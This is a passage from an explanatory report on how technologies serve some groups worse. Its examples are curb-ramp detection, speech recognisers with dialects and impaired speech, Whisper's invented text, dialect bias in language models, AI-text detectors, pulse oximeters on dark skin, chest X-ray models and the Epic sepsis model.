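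Later work suggests that more data can remove many errors, though perhaps not all. *RampNet* (O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) combined city records of ramp locations with Google Street View to produce more than 210,000 labelled images. An earlier model found 78.7% of ramps, but only a third of the places it marked as ramps were ramps. The new model scored 0.92 on a measure that combines missed ramps and false detections, where 1 is perfect.

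Careful labelling mattered as well as the number of images. O'Meara and colleagues trained a model to place the labels, first using 20,698 images that volunteers had labelled incompletely, and it found 76.7% of ramps. After further training on 312 thoroughly labelled images, it found 89.0%, with fewer false detections.

The researchers also sorted 100 of the remaining labelling errors by cause. In 43 cases the picture was ambiguous, and in 27 something blocked the view. More training images can't reveal a ramp behind a parked van, although a second photograph from another angle might. These recognisable causes suggest that most of the remaining errors follow a pattern. But the model was trained and tested in the same three cities, New York, Portland and Bend, so it may make stranger mistakes elsewhere.

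The choice of cities also resulted from uneven data. Of 178 US cities in another study by Deitz and colleagues, 90% published data on streets, 34% on sidewalks and 10% on curb ramps. Drivers are therefore much better represented in public data than wheelchair users.

### Streets that report their own problems

Boston's Street Bump app is a well-known early example of city data that covers some neighbourhoods better than others. The app used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes and sent their locations to the city. In 2013 the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones, so potholes in their neighbourhoods could go unreported.

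A modest rule for filtering reports can make this much worse. Suppose the city inspects a spot after three reports, and an average of ten phones with the app pass each pothole in one neighbourhood but only one does in another. With random variation in traffic, the city would inspect over 99% of potholes in the first neighbourhood and 8% in the second, even if the roads were equally bad.

Boston's Street Bump app is better evidence of a risk that officials noticed than of harm, though people often cite it as a case of harm. A 2014 White House report on big data credited the city with giving the app first to road inspectors, who drove through every part of Boston. This made up for the shortage of phones in some neighbourhoods, but the app still collected no data on sidewalks because the phones were in cars.

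In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began planning Sidewalk Toronto, a new waterfront district with sensors throughout. Much of the opposition concerned privacy, but critics such as Treviranus also warned that a city run on data would serve typical residents and overlook people who differ from them. The company cancelled the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. It never built the district, so neither side's arguments were tested.

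Traffic signals illustrate the critics' concern. Suppose most people cross a road in 15 seconds and a few need 25. A system that minimises average waiting time might allow 18 seconds. The slower pedestrians may then stop using the crossing, and their absence from later data will make 18 seconds look sufficient. The same feedback loop can drive badly served users away from an app.

Sensors can also help slower pedestrians. Britain's Puffin crossings hold traffic for longer when they detect someone still on the road. They don't need to recognise a wheelchair or predict a walking speed to do this.

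## Why do speech and language systems serve some speakers worse?

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with people whose accent, dialect or voice is rare in their training recordings. In recent tests, the best systems made few errors with mildly impaired speech but got about half or more of the words wrong when the impairment was severe. Newer systems have not reliably closed the gap between accents. Large language models tend to do worse in languages with little written material online, and some have judged people more harshly for writing in dialect. These models have also given blind and deaf people better tools than earlier software could.

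### From sound to words

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A neural network then estimates which speech sounds or letters fit these measurements. Several word sequences may fit about equally well, so the system also estimates how likely each sequence is as a piece of language. In older designs, an *acoustic model* handles the sound, a *language model* handles the words, and the system picks the words that maximise

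P(sound | words) × P(words).

A speaker of African American English might say "he a pastor", leaving out "is" as the dialect's grammar allows. The sound might fit "he a pastor" three times better than "he's a pastor". But if the language model assigns ten times the probability to "he's a pastor", the system will write "he's a pastor".

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, combines both jobs in one network. It writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far, so it still favors likely words. This usually helps, for instance when a cough covers half a word, but it can cause errors when the right word is unlikely. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who said "Callier Center", which one system transcribed as "Calgary center".

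### Word error rate

To measure accuracy, testers compare the system's transcript with a human one. They count the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems' transcripts of the five-word sentence "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which gets one word wrong, so its error rate is 20%. The other wrote "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" with "to" and drops "you", so its error rate is 40%. The second transcript has twice the error rate but is much easier to understand. It scored 90% on a separate measure of meaning, while the first scored 42%.

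The error rate can also exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the system writes "stop at the shop", the three added words make it 300%.

For people who stutter, a speech recognition system's measured error rate depends on whether the human transcriber wrote down every repetition or only the intended words. Someone dictating an email wants the intended words, while a speech therapist may need every repetition. Toyin and colleagues tested 11 models against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary model had the lowest error rate for intended words, at 13.9%. Another NVIDIA model had the lowest error rate for exactly what people said, at 17.2%, but ranked fifth for intended words.

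### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

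These averages understate the difference in how useful the transcripts were. If we count a transcript as useless when its error rate is above 50%, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Dialect seems to explain much of the gap. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used fewer features of African American English than those in Washington, DC, or rural North Carolina. The median error rate for the Rochester speakers was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% for white speakers at two sites in California.

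The researchers then tried to find out which part of the systems was at fault. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group used, so vocabulary wasn't the problem. To check grammar, they measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of next words a language model treats as plausible. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Overall, though, the Black speakers' interviews were easier to predict, perhaps because they contained fewer different words.

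Even when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers. This suggests that differences in pronunciation and rhythm contributed to the gap. The researchers thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data, but they couldn't inspect that data. The two groups also came from different parts of the country, so regional accents may explain some of the gap.

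### Have newer systems closed the gap?

Training sets have grown much larger since then, and OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight collections of English accents. In each collection, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent with the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It shrank significantly over time in only two collections, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems.

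With only 16 systems, the study could easily miss a slow improvement. Its most striking figure is a 65-point rise in the error rate, from one system to the next, for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language. But the two systems came from different developers. The first was OpenAI's, and the second was Meta's, which was designed to cover more than 1,000 languages. Developers may not notice such failures, because only 12 of the 61 tests they reported for these systems included a range of accents.

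*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined 10,036 utterances for two features of the dialect, shortened word endings ("tes" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are". Shortened endings mainly caused errors in the word itself, while a missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of the same speech recognition model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to these features did not consistently shrink. More data of the usual kind may therefore help everyone without removing the disadvantage for speakers of the dialect.

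Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that speech recognition failures made African American users feel "othered". Mojarad and Tang add that users change how they speak to get a result. If a company then trains on those recordings, its data will underrepresent the dialect its users normally speak.

### Speech impairments, deafness and age

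Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech, often because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight services on eight speakers with dysarthria. Zhao, Choi and colleagues published a similar test in the journal *The Laryngoscope*, of four services on 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers.

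| Speakers | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Mild dysarthria | 1–2% for the leading services |
| Severe dysarthria | Over 51% for every service |
| Hearing people | 5% on average |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, speech easy to understand | 10% on average |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, speech hard to understand | 86% on average |

The average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers was 53%, but individual figures were far lower for some and far higher for others. The dysarthria figures are rough because only two speakers had a mild impairment and only four had a severe one.

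Some of the errors were easy to prevent. When transcribing severely impaired speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes wrote in the wrong language. Instructing it to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60% to 53%, mainly by preventing this mistake. The same kind of instruction did not consistently help Google's Gemini models.

Ordinary conversation is harder for speech systems to transcribe than a clean recording. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients. The most accurate, a general-purpose service from Amazon, had an average error rate of 59%. The rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, largely because the system assigned words to the wrong speaker, so a patient's "no" could appear in the record as the nurse's.

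Children's voices are higher than adults', and their pronunciation is less consistent. Attia and colleagues reported in 2023 that a medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 13.2% when transcribing American schoolchildren talking about science. Further training on children's speech cut it to 8.6%.

Metzger and colleagues cite studies from 2007 and 2008 that found higher error rates for older people, but the systems those studies tested are long obsolete. Age itself may matter less than conditions that become more common with age, such as Parkinson's disease and stroke.

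### Text that nobody said

Whisper sometimes adds sentences that have no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful because the invented text contained violence, false information about people, or phrases that made the speaker sound like a broadcaster.

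The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses may explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. During a pause, the sound gives the model little information, so its text depends mostly on which words usually follow one another. By the researchers' statistical model, an increase in silence from 15% to 41% would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%:

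e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28.

This is a modest effect. Recordings with more words also had higher odds, while age made no significant difference.

The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, because the researchers looked for text that changed when they ran each recording twice and would have missed any invented sentence that came out the same both times. In December 2023, after OpenAI updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings. But the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often the other services invent text on other recordings.

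Newer models still have the problem, mostly when nobody is speaking:

- Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the large-v3 version of Whisper wrote words for 62% of 42 recordings of room noise and 90% of 1,168 other sounds without speech. The test left out one of Whisper's usual safeguards, which may have raised these figures.
- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR wrote text for about 25% of files that contained only noise.
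- On ordinary speech, *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found invented text in about 0.014% of English recordings for four recent models. The rate was 0.12% to 0.23% for dialects and 0.3% to 0.4% for speech that mixed languages.

The rates in the last test were low, but dialect speakers were roughly 9 to 16 times as likely as English speakers to get invented text.

Training a speech recognition model on silence can reduce how often it invents words, but can also make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise recordings, but it recovered 41% of the phrases actually spoken in other recordings, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli therefore added training recordings in which a synthetic voice says commonly invented phrases, such as "thank you for watching". The best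 resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases.

Invented text is hard to spot because it often fits the subject. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations. In an interview about the death of the speaker's mother, Whisper added a sentence that included the words "My wife, whom I loved so much".

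Hospitals have used Whisper to help write medical notes. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one Whisper-based product, made by Nabla, deleted the original audio for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence would have had no recording to check. OpenAI told the AP that it was working to reduce invented text.

### What recordings from disabled speakers have achieved

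From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for standard tests of dysarthric speech had 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has since collected enough to use 415 hours from 524 people in its 2025 competition. These speakers had Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a past stroke.

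The best existing model, a 2022 version of Whisper, had an error rate of 17.8%. The winning team trained an NVIDIA model further on the project's recordings and reached 8.1% on people whose voices were not in the training data. Without further training, Whisper's newer large-v3 version did worse than the 2022 version, with an error rate of 22.8%.

People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training audio, but people with ALS gained more. The average error rate per speaker fell from 18.5% to 9.6% for people with Parkinson's and from 16.3% to 5.1% for people with ALS. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. The test included too few people with the other three conditions to report separate results, so their error rates could still be high even though the overall average was 8.1%.

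Google researchers got a similar result by adding about 1,000 hours of impaired speech to a general recogniser's training data. These recordings made up less than 1% of the data, but they cut errors on impaired speech by 33% for prompted phrases and 26% for conversation, without a significant loss on standard tests. They also closed 64% of the gap between the general recogniser and models adapted to one person's voice. Both projects are good evidence that scarce data was a large part of the problem for impaired speech.

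### A deaf applicant's video interview

Some employers ask job applicants to record answers to set questions. Software can transcribe the answers and score the text, so a recognition error may look like a poor answer. Deaf applicants who rely on captions may also misunderstand a question if its caption is wrong.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video interview platform. The complaint was on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for a human captioner and Intuit refused. Intuit then rejected her and sent feedback advising her to practise "active listening".

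HireVue's chief executive said the complaint had no merit and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment in the interview. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations. If HireVue is right, no algorithm scored her speech, but poor captions could still have put her at a disadvantage. The dispute also shows how little applicants can tell about which parts of an interview are automated.

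### Languages with little training data

Whisper officially covers 99 languages, but Zolkepli's test suggests that it is unusable in some of them. The test counted wrong characters, not wrong words. Whisper large-v3 made about one error per 100 characters in Spanish, Italian and Dutch. In Amharic, Khmer and Somali, it made more errors than there were characters to transcribe. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 20 recordings per language, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be in doubt.

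Language models have improved more evenly. In 2023 OpenAI machine-translated a multiple-choice exam into 26 languages, and GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English but 62% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers. Some of that gap may have come from bad translation. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on human translations of the exam into 14 languages. It scored around 90% in most of them, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. Because the exam is multiple-choice, it tests whether the model understands questions in Yoruba but not whether it can write the language naturally.

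Dialects can be scarce in training data even when the language as a whole has plenty. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open training collections. Common quality filters also remove text in African American English more often than text in standard American English.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models treated people differently depending on their dialect. They gave GPT-4 and several older models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7% of these writers, compared with 62.1% of those who used standard American English.

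When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more positive answers. Training had apparently reduced openly racist statements without removing the association with dialect. A company that tests its model only with questions about race would miss that association.

The trials were artificial, since no court decides guilt from a few lines of text. But an employer might well use a language model to sort written applications, and a small difference in each judgment could affect many people.

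The problem extends beyond American English and older models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that language models associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. In their tests, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect caused more bias than showing it text in that dialect. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

### Detectors that accuse non-native writers

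Software that claims to detect AI-written text often relies on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the words are, because language models tend to choose predictable words. People writing in a second language may also use common words and simple sentences, so their text can look AI-written.

In 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but only about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the non-native writers' vocabulary, the false alarm rate fell to about 12%.

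Later detectors have done better. Turnitin, which sells one to universities, reported in 2023 that its detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of English learners' texts and 1.3% of native speakers' texts, counting only those of at least 300 words. In 2024, researchers at the testing company ETS found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors they had built for essays from a graduate admissions test. The early result doesn't apply to every detector, but even a rate of 1.4% would wrongly flag 140 of every 10,000 honest essays.

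### New tools, and pressure to sound average

General-purpose models can help people whom other technology excludes by turning images into speech and speech into text. The Danish company Be My Eyes runs an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Since 2023 the app has also used an OpenAI model to describe photographs and answer questions about them.

Two diary studies by Gonzalez Penuela, Azenkot and colleagues suggest that the newer models are a large improvement. In the 2024 study, 16 blind and low-vision people rated their satisfaction with an older kind of image description at 2.76 out of 5. In the 2025 study, an app built on a multimodal language model scored 4.15, although this early result covers only 60 diary entries from six people. Some participants trusted the newer app with questions about medicine doses, where a convincingly worded mistake could be dangerous.

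Captions have improved too, especially when people correct them. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing readers found corrected automatic captions understandable. They also cared about aspects of quality that standard accuracy measures don't capture.

Treviranus, who is otherwise very critical of AI, calls it "life changing" when it translates images, speech, sound and movement into accessible forms. But in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024) she worries about teenagers with learning differences who use ChatGPT to sound "normal". She told This is HCD that people who rely on communication aids can lose their quirky expressions when they accept the software's suggestions. She thinks others may then become less comfortable with anyone who still sounds different.

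An experiment that didn't involve disabled people gives this worry some support. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', and saved the Americans more time. The trade-off may be different for disabled people. Someone who types with their eyes at a few words a minute may gladly accept a bland sentence to keep up with a conversation, but still want their own words for a joke.

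## What happens when medical devices and hospital models meet patients unlike those they were built on?

Fingertip sensors tend to overestimate blood oxygen more in people with dark skin, so they miss more cases of dangerously low oxygen, and the error carries over into any model that uses the readings. Some chest X-ray models have missed disease more often in women and Black patients, but the pattern varies between tests. A sepsis model sold to hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it at one of them. AI has also improved care in randomised trials, though few of these reported their patients' race.

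### How a pulse oximeter infers oxygen

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in a person's arteries that is carrying oxygen. Doctors use this estimate to decide who needs extra oxygen or should be admitted to hospital. An exact figure requires a blood sample from an artery.

The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so part of the signal pulses. The device compares the two colours:

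R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

Skin and bone don't pulse, so dividing by the steady signal should cancel their effect. A formula then turns R into a percentage. A common textbook version, 110 − 25R, gives 95% when R is 0.6. Manufacturers find their own formula by giving volunteers air with less and less oxygen, taking arterial blood at each stage, and fitting a curve to the results, so the volunteers' measurements are the device's training data.

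In practice, melanin's effect doesn't cancel out completely, partly because each lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. If this lowers R by 0.06, the textbook formula gives a reading 1.5 points too high.

Suppose a device reads 1.5 points higher on darker-skinned volunteers, who make up a tenth of the calibration group. A calibration curve that minimises the average squared error will make it read 0.15 points too low on lighter skin and 1.35 points too high on darker skin. If the two groups were equal in size, it would read 0.75 points too low on lighter skin and 0.75 points too high on darker skin. The 1.5-point gap would remain unless the device also measured skin colour or used light that melanin affects less. Manufacturers still seem to test and calibrate mostly on light-skinned people,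 according to Undark (2025).

### Low oxygen behind a normal reading

Anaesthetists had known about the problem for years when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan drew wide attention to it in 2020. They collected pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken from the same patient within ten minutes of each other. They then counted how often the blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures doctors.

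| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The Michigan figures come from 749 readings of Black patients and 2,778 of white patients, and they barely changed after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation. Doctors mostly order arterial blood tests for patients they are worried about, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a healthier person with the same reading. How doctors choose patients for testing is less likely to explain the difference between the groups.

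Later studies found the same pattern in other patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a racial gap in accuracy on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive care.

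These studies used recorded race, a rough guide to skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured skin colour with a handheld instrument. They tested five cheap models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients at home, using 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

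That matters because the health service had told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The choice of device also mattered a great deal, since the worst model for light skin missed a larger share of cases than the best one for dark skin.

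Darker-skinned patients had fewer false alarms. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift made readings on dark skin more accurate at healthy levels and less accurate at dangerously low ones. The figures may not apply exactly to people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the effect of skin tone.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve this, because the error varies with skin tone, the device and the oxygen level. The veterans' study also found that readings for Black patients were more scattered, which a fixed correction cannot change. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) attributes only part of the harm to differences in the average error.

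It is harder to show how much the errors damage health. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that patients with hidden low oxygen generally had worse outcomes, but that the evidence was too limited to draw firm conclusions about differences between racial groups.

### When other software uses the reading

Oximeter error can also affect how doctors grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. They often grade its severity by counting the breathing disturbances that lower the oximeter reading by at least 4 points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two large groups of Americans. The share of disturbances that met this criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the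 other.

A constant error in the oxygen readings would disappear when the software subtracts one reading from another, so the number of disturbances counted changes only if the error grows as oxygen falls. If a patient's true level drops from 96% to 92% but the reading drops from 96% to 93%, the software sees a drop of three points instead of four and doesn't count the disturbance. Black participants might instead have had milder disturbances, but a score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. That score was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores were not.

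A hospital model that takes oxygen readings as an input has the same problem. If its training labels also come from the oximeter, the model can appear equally accurate for everyone, much like the model that used cost as a proxy for illness, although arterial blood tests would reveal the error.

### What regulators ask of oximeters

Until recently, the main international standard judged oximeters by one number, which combines the average error (bias) with the scatter around it:

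A = √(bias² + scatter²).

A gap between groups may not show up in this number. Suppose a device has a scatter of 3 points and reads 0.75 points low on light skin and 0.75 points high on dark skin. Squaring removes the sign, so A is 3.1 for both groups. But if the errors follow a bell curve, when the true level is 91%, the device will read above 94% for 11% of light-skinned patients and 23% of dark-skinned patients.

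Martin and colleagues found the same weakness in their data, where A did not vary consistently with skin tone. The old standard also required only ten test subjects and had no requirements about their skin. The new edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more participants across the range of skin pigmentation, lowers the maximum value of A, and adds a separate test for differences in bias.

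In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended diverse testing but did not require it. According to an analysis of the agency's clearance documents reported in Sleep Review, only 25% of oximeter summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

The FDA proposed stricter advice in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a non-binding draft in April 2026. It recommends at least 150 participants, two methods of recording skin tone, and a limit on how much the bias may vary. Martin and colleagues think the limit is too loose because it would allow bias to vary by 1.5 points over a wide range of skin tones, which is at the upper end of what they found in devices with very unequal rates of missed cases.

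Companies still advertise a single overall error figure. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That indicates small errors overall, but a buyer would also need to know how far, and in which direction, the readings are biased for each skin tone.

Outside bodies, rather than Britain's medicines regulator (the MHRA), approve oximeters. They are expected to check devices against the international standard, although it isn't mandatory, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The MHRA now asks applicants how they will address bias, and the health service has updated its guidance on oximeters and dark skin, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New action to tackle ethnic and other biases in medical devices*. These changes don't correct the devices people already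 have at home.

### Chest X-rays and missed disease

When a model that reads X-rays labels a sick patient healthy, that patient may wait longer for a doctor. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on more than 700,000 chest X-rays from three American collections and measured how often the models labelled sick patients "no finding". The error was generally more common among women, Black patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was even more common in some overlapping groups, such as Hispanic women.

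Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the study couldn't establish the cause. Software had extracted the labels treated as correct from radiologists' reports, and its mistakes might differ between groups. The groups also had different rates of disease, which can make a single threshold miss more cases in one group even when the model ranks patients equally well in both.

In *Science Advances* in 2025, Yang and colleagues tested a newer model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from several countries. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of hand-made labels. It missed disease in women and Black patients more often than radiologists did. For conditions such as an enlarged heart, it missed about half of the cases among Black women.

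*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, published in October 2026, reports a result in the opposite direction. On X-rays from one of the collections that Seyyed-Kalantari used, its model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients. The rates for women (46%) and men (48%) were almost the same. But among patients without the condition, the model wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients and 6% of white patients.

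Those figures suggest that the model gave Black patients higher scores, though it ranked patients about equally well in both groups. The condition was probably also more common among Black patients, since the published rates imply that it appeared in roughly a fifth of their X-rays, compared with a seventh of white patients'. A hospital therefore can't assume that a new model will miss disease in the same groups as an older one.

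### Letting software find the badly served patients

The October 2026 study was mainly about subgroups that nobody had thought to record. The researchers trained their model on about 179,000 X-rays, then used a second program to sort other X-rays into groups. It described each image in two ways: by its visual features, as measured by a general-purpose image model, and by the X-ray model's prediction. Roughly, the program chose groups that gave a high value to

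P(group) × P(features | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ,

where γ controls how much the predictions count. The program received no information about the patients. Afterwards, the researchers compared each group with hospital records to see what its members had in common.

The program found 15 groups. Some of them appear below, with the characteristics that were unusually common in each.

| Group | Enlarged hearts detected | Other X-rays correctly cleared |
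| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 47% | 94% |
| Men with high body mass | 10% | 95% |
| No common characteristic found | 22% | 96% |
| Support devices such as tubes, interpreter needed | 37% | 96% |
| Pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 77% | 76% |
| X-rays that the model flagged | 98% | 2% |

An ordinary test by body mass alone would have missed the problem in the second row, because the model detected 47% of cases among all patients with a body mass index above 40, the same as overall. The 10% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, but even 20% would be poor. Needing an interpreter can't change how a heart looks on an X-ray, so it is probably associated with something else, such as how ill patients are when they reach hospital.

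Some of the large gaps follow from the method. In a group made up almost entirely of flagged X-rays, the model will have a detection rate near 100% and clear hardly anyone, even if it works equally well for all patients. The researchers also compared how well the model ranked patients within each group, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Only the flagged group differed significantly from the rest, and ranking is harder in any group whose scores are all similar. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the method can suggest where to look than that the 15 differences it found reflect real differences in quality.

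The researchers checked the method in several ways:

- They added bright lines and hospital tags to X-rays, mostly those of sick patients, so that a model would learn to rely on them. Without being told about these marks, the program separated all four combinations of line and tag.
- They retrained the X-ray model to do better on the group with many pacemakers. On a set of 200 X-rays with separate pacemaker labels, its accuracy for pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, a gain small enough to be chance.
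- They replaced the general-purpose image model with a medical one. The program again found a group with many pacemakers, but it no longer found the men with high body mass. It found a group of older patients instead, in which the model detected only 17% of cases.

The last check shows that the groups depend on the features the program uses, so a hospital would benefit from running the program more than once. The hospital could then ask radiologists themselves to read the X-rays of badly served patients, even if nobody knows what those patients have in common.

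### A sepsis model at a new hospital

A model can also fail because a hospital differs from the ones that supplied its data. Epic, a large American maker of medical records software, used about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to develop a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

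Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). When they compared a stay with sepsis to one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher risk score only 63% of the time. At the threshold the hospital used, it flagged 18% of all stays but detected only 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About seven out of eight alerts were false.

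Epic's ranking figures don't include a detection rate at the same threshold, but one can be estimated. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, and 17% of those without it trigger an alert, as in Michigan, Epic's figures imply that the model should have detected 52% to 65% of cases. The same calculation gives 31% for the Michigan ranking score, close to the 33% observed.

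A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues at the same hospital suggests one reason for the drop. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that reflect what doctors already suspected. Those data are of little use as a warning, and they will vary between hospitals whose doctors order tests at different times.

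Image models can also learn clues that only work locally. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from two institutions, where 34% and 1% of the images showed the disease. Knowing only which institution an X-ray came from was enough to rank patients correctly 86% of the time. By the same measure, the model scored 93% on new X-rays from those two institutions and 82% on X-rays from a third, where that clue was useless.

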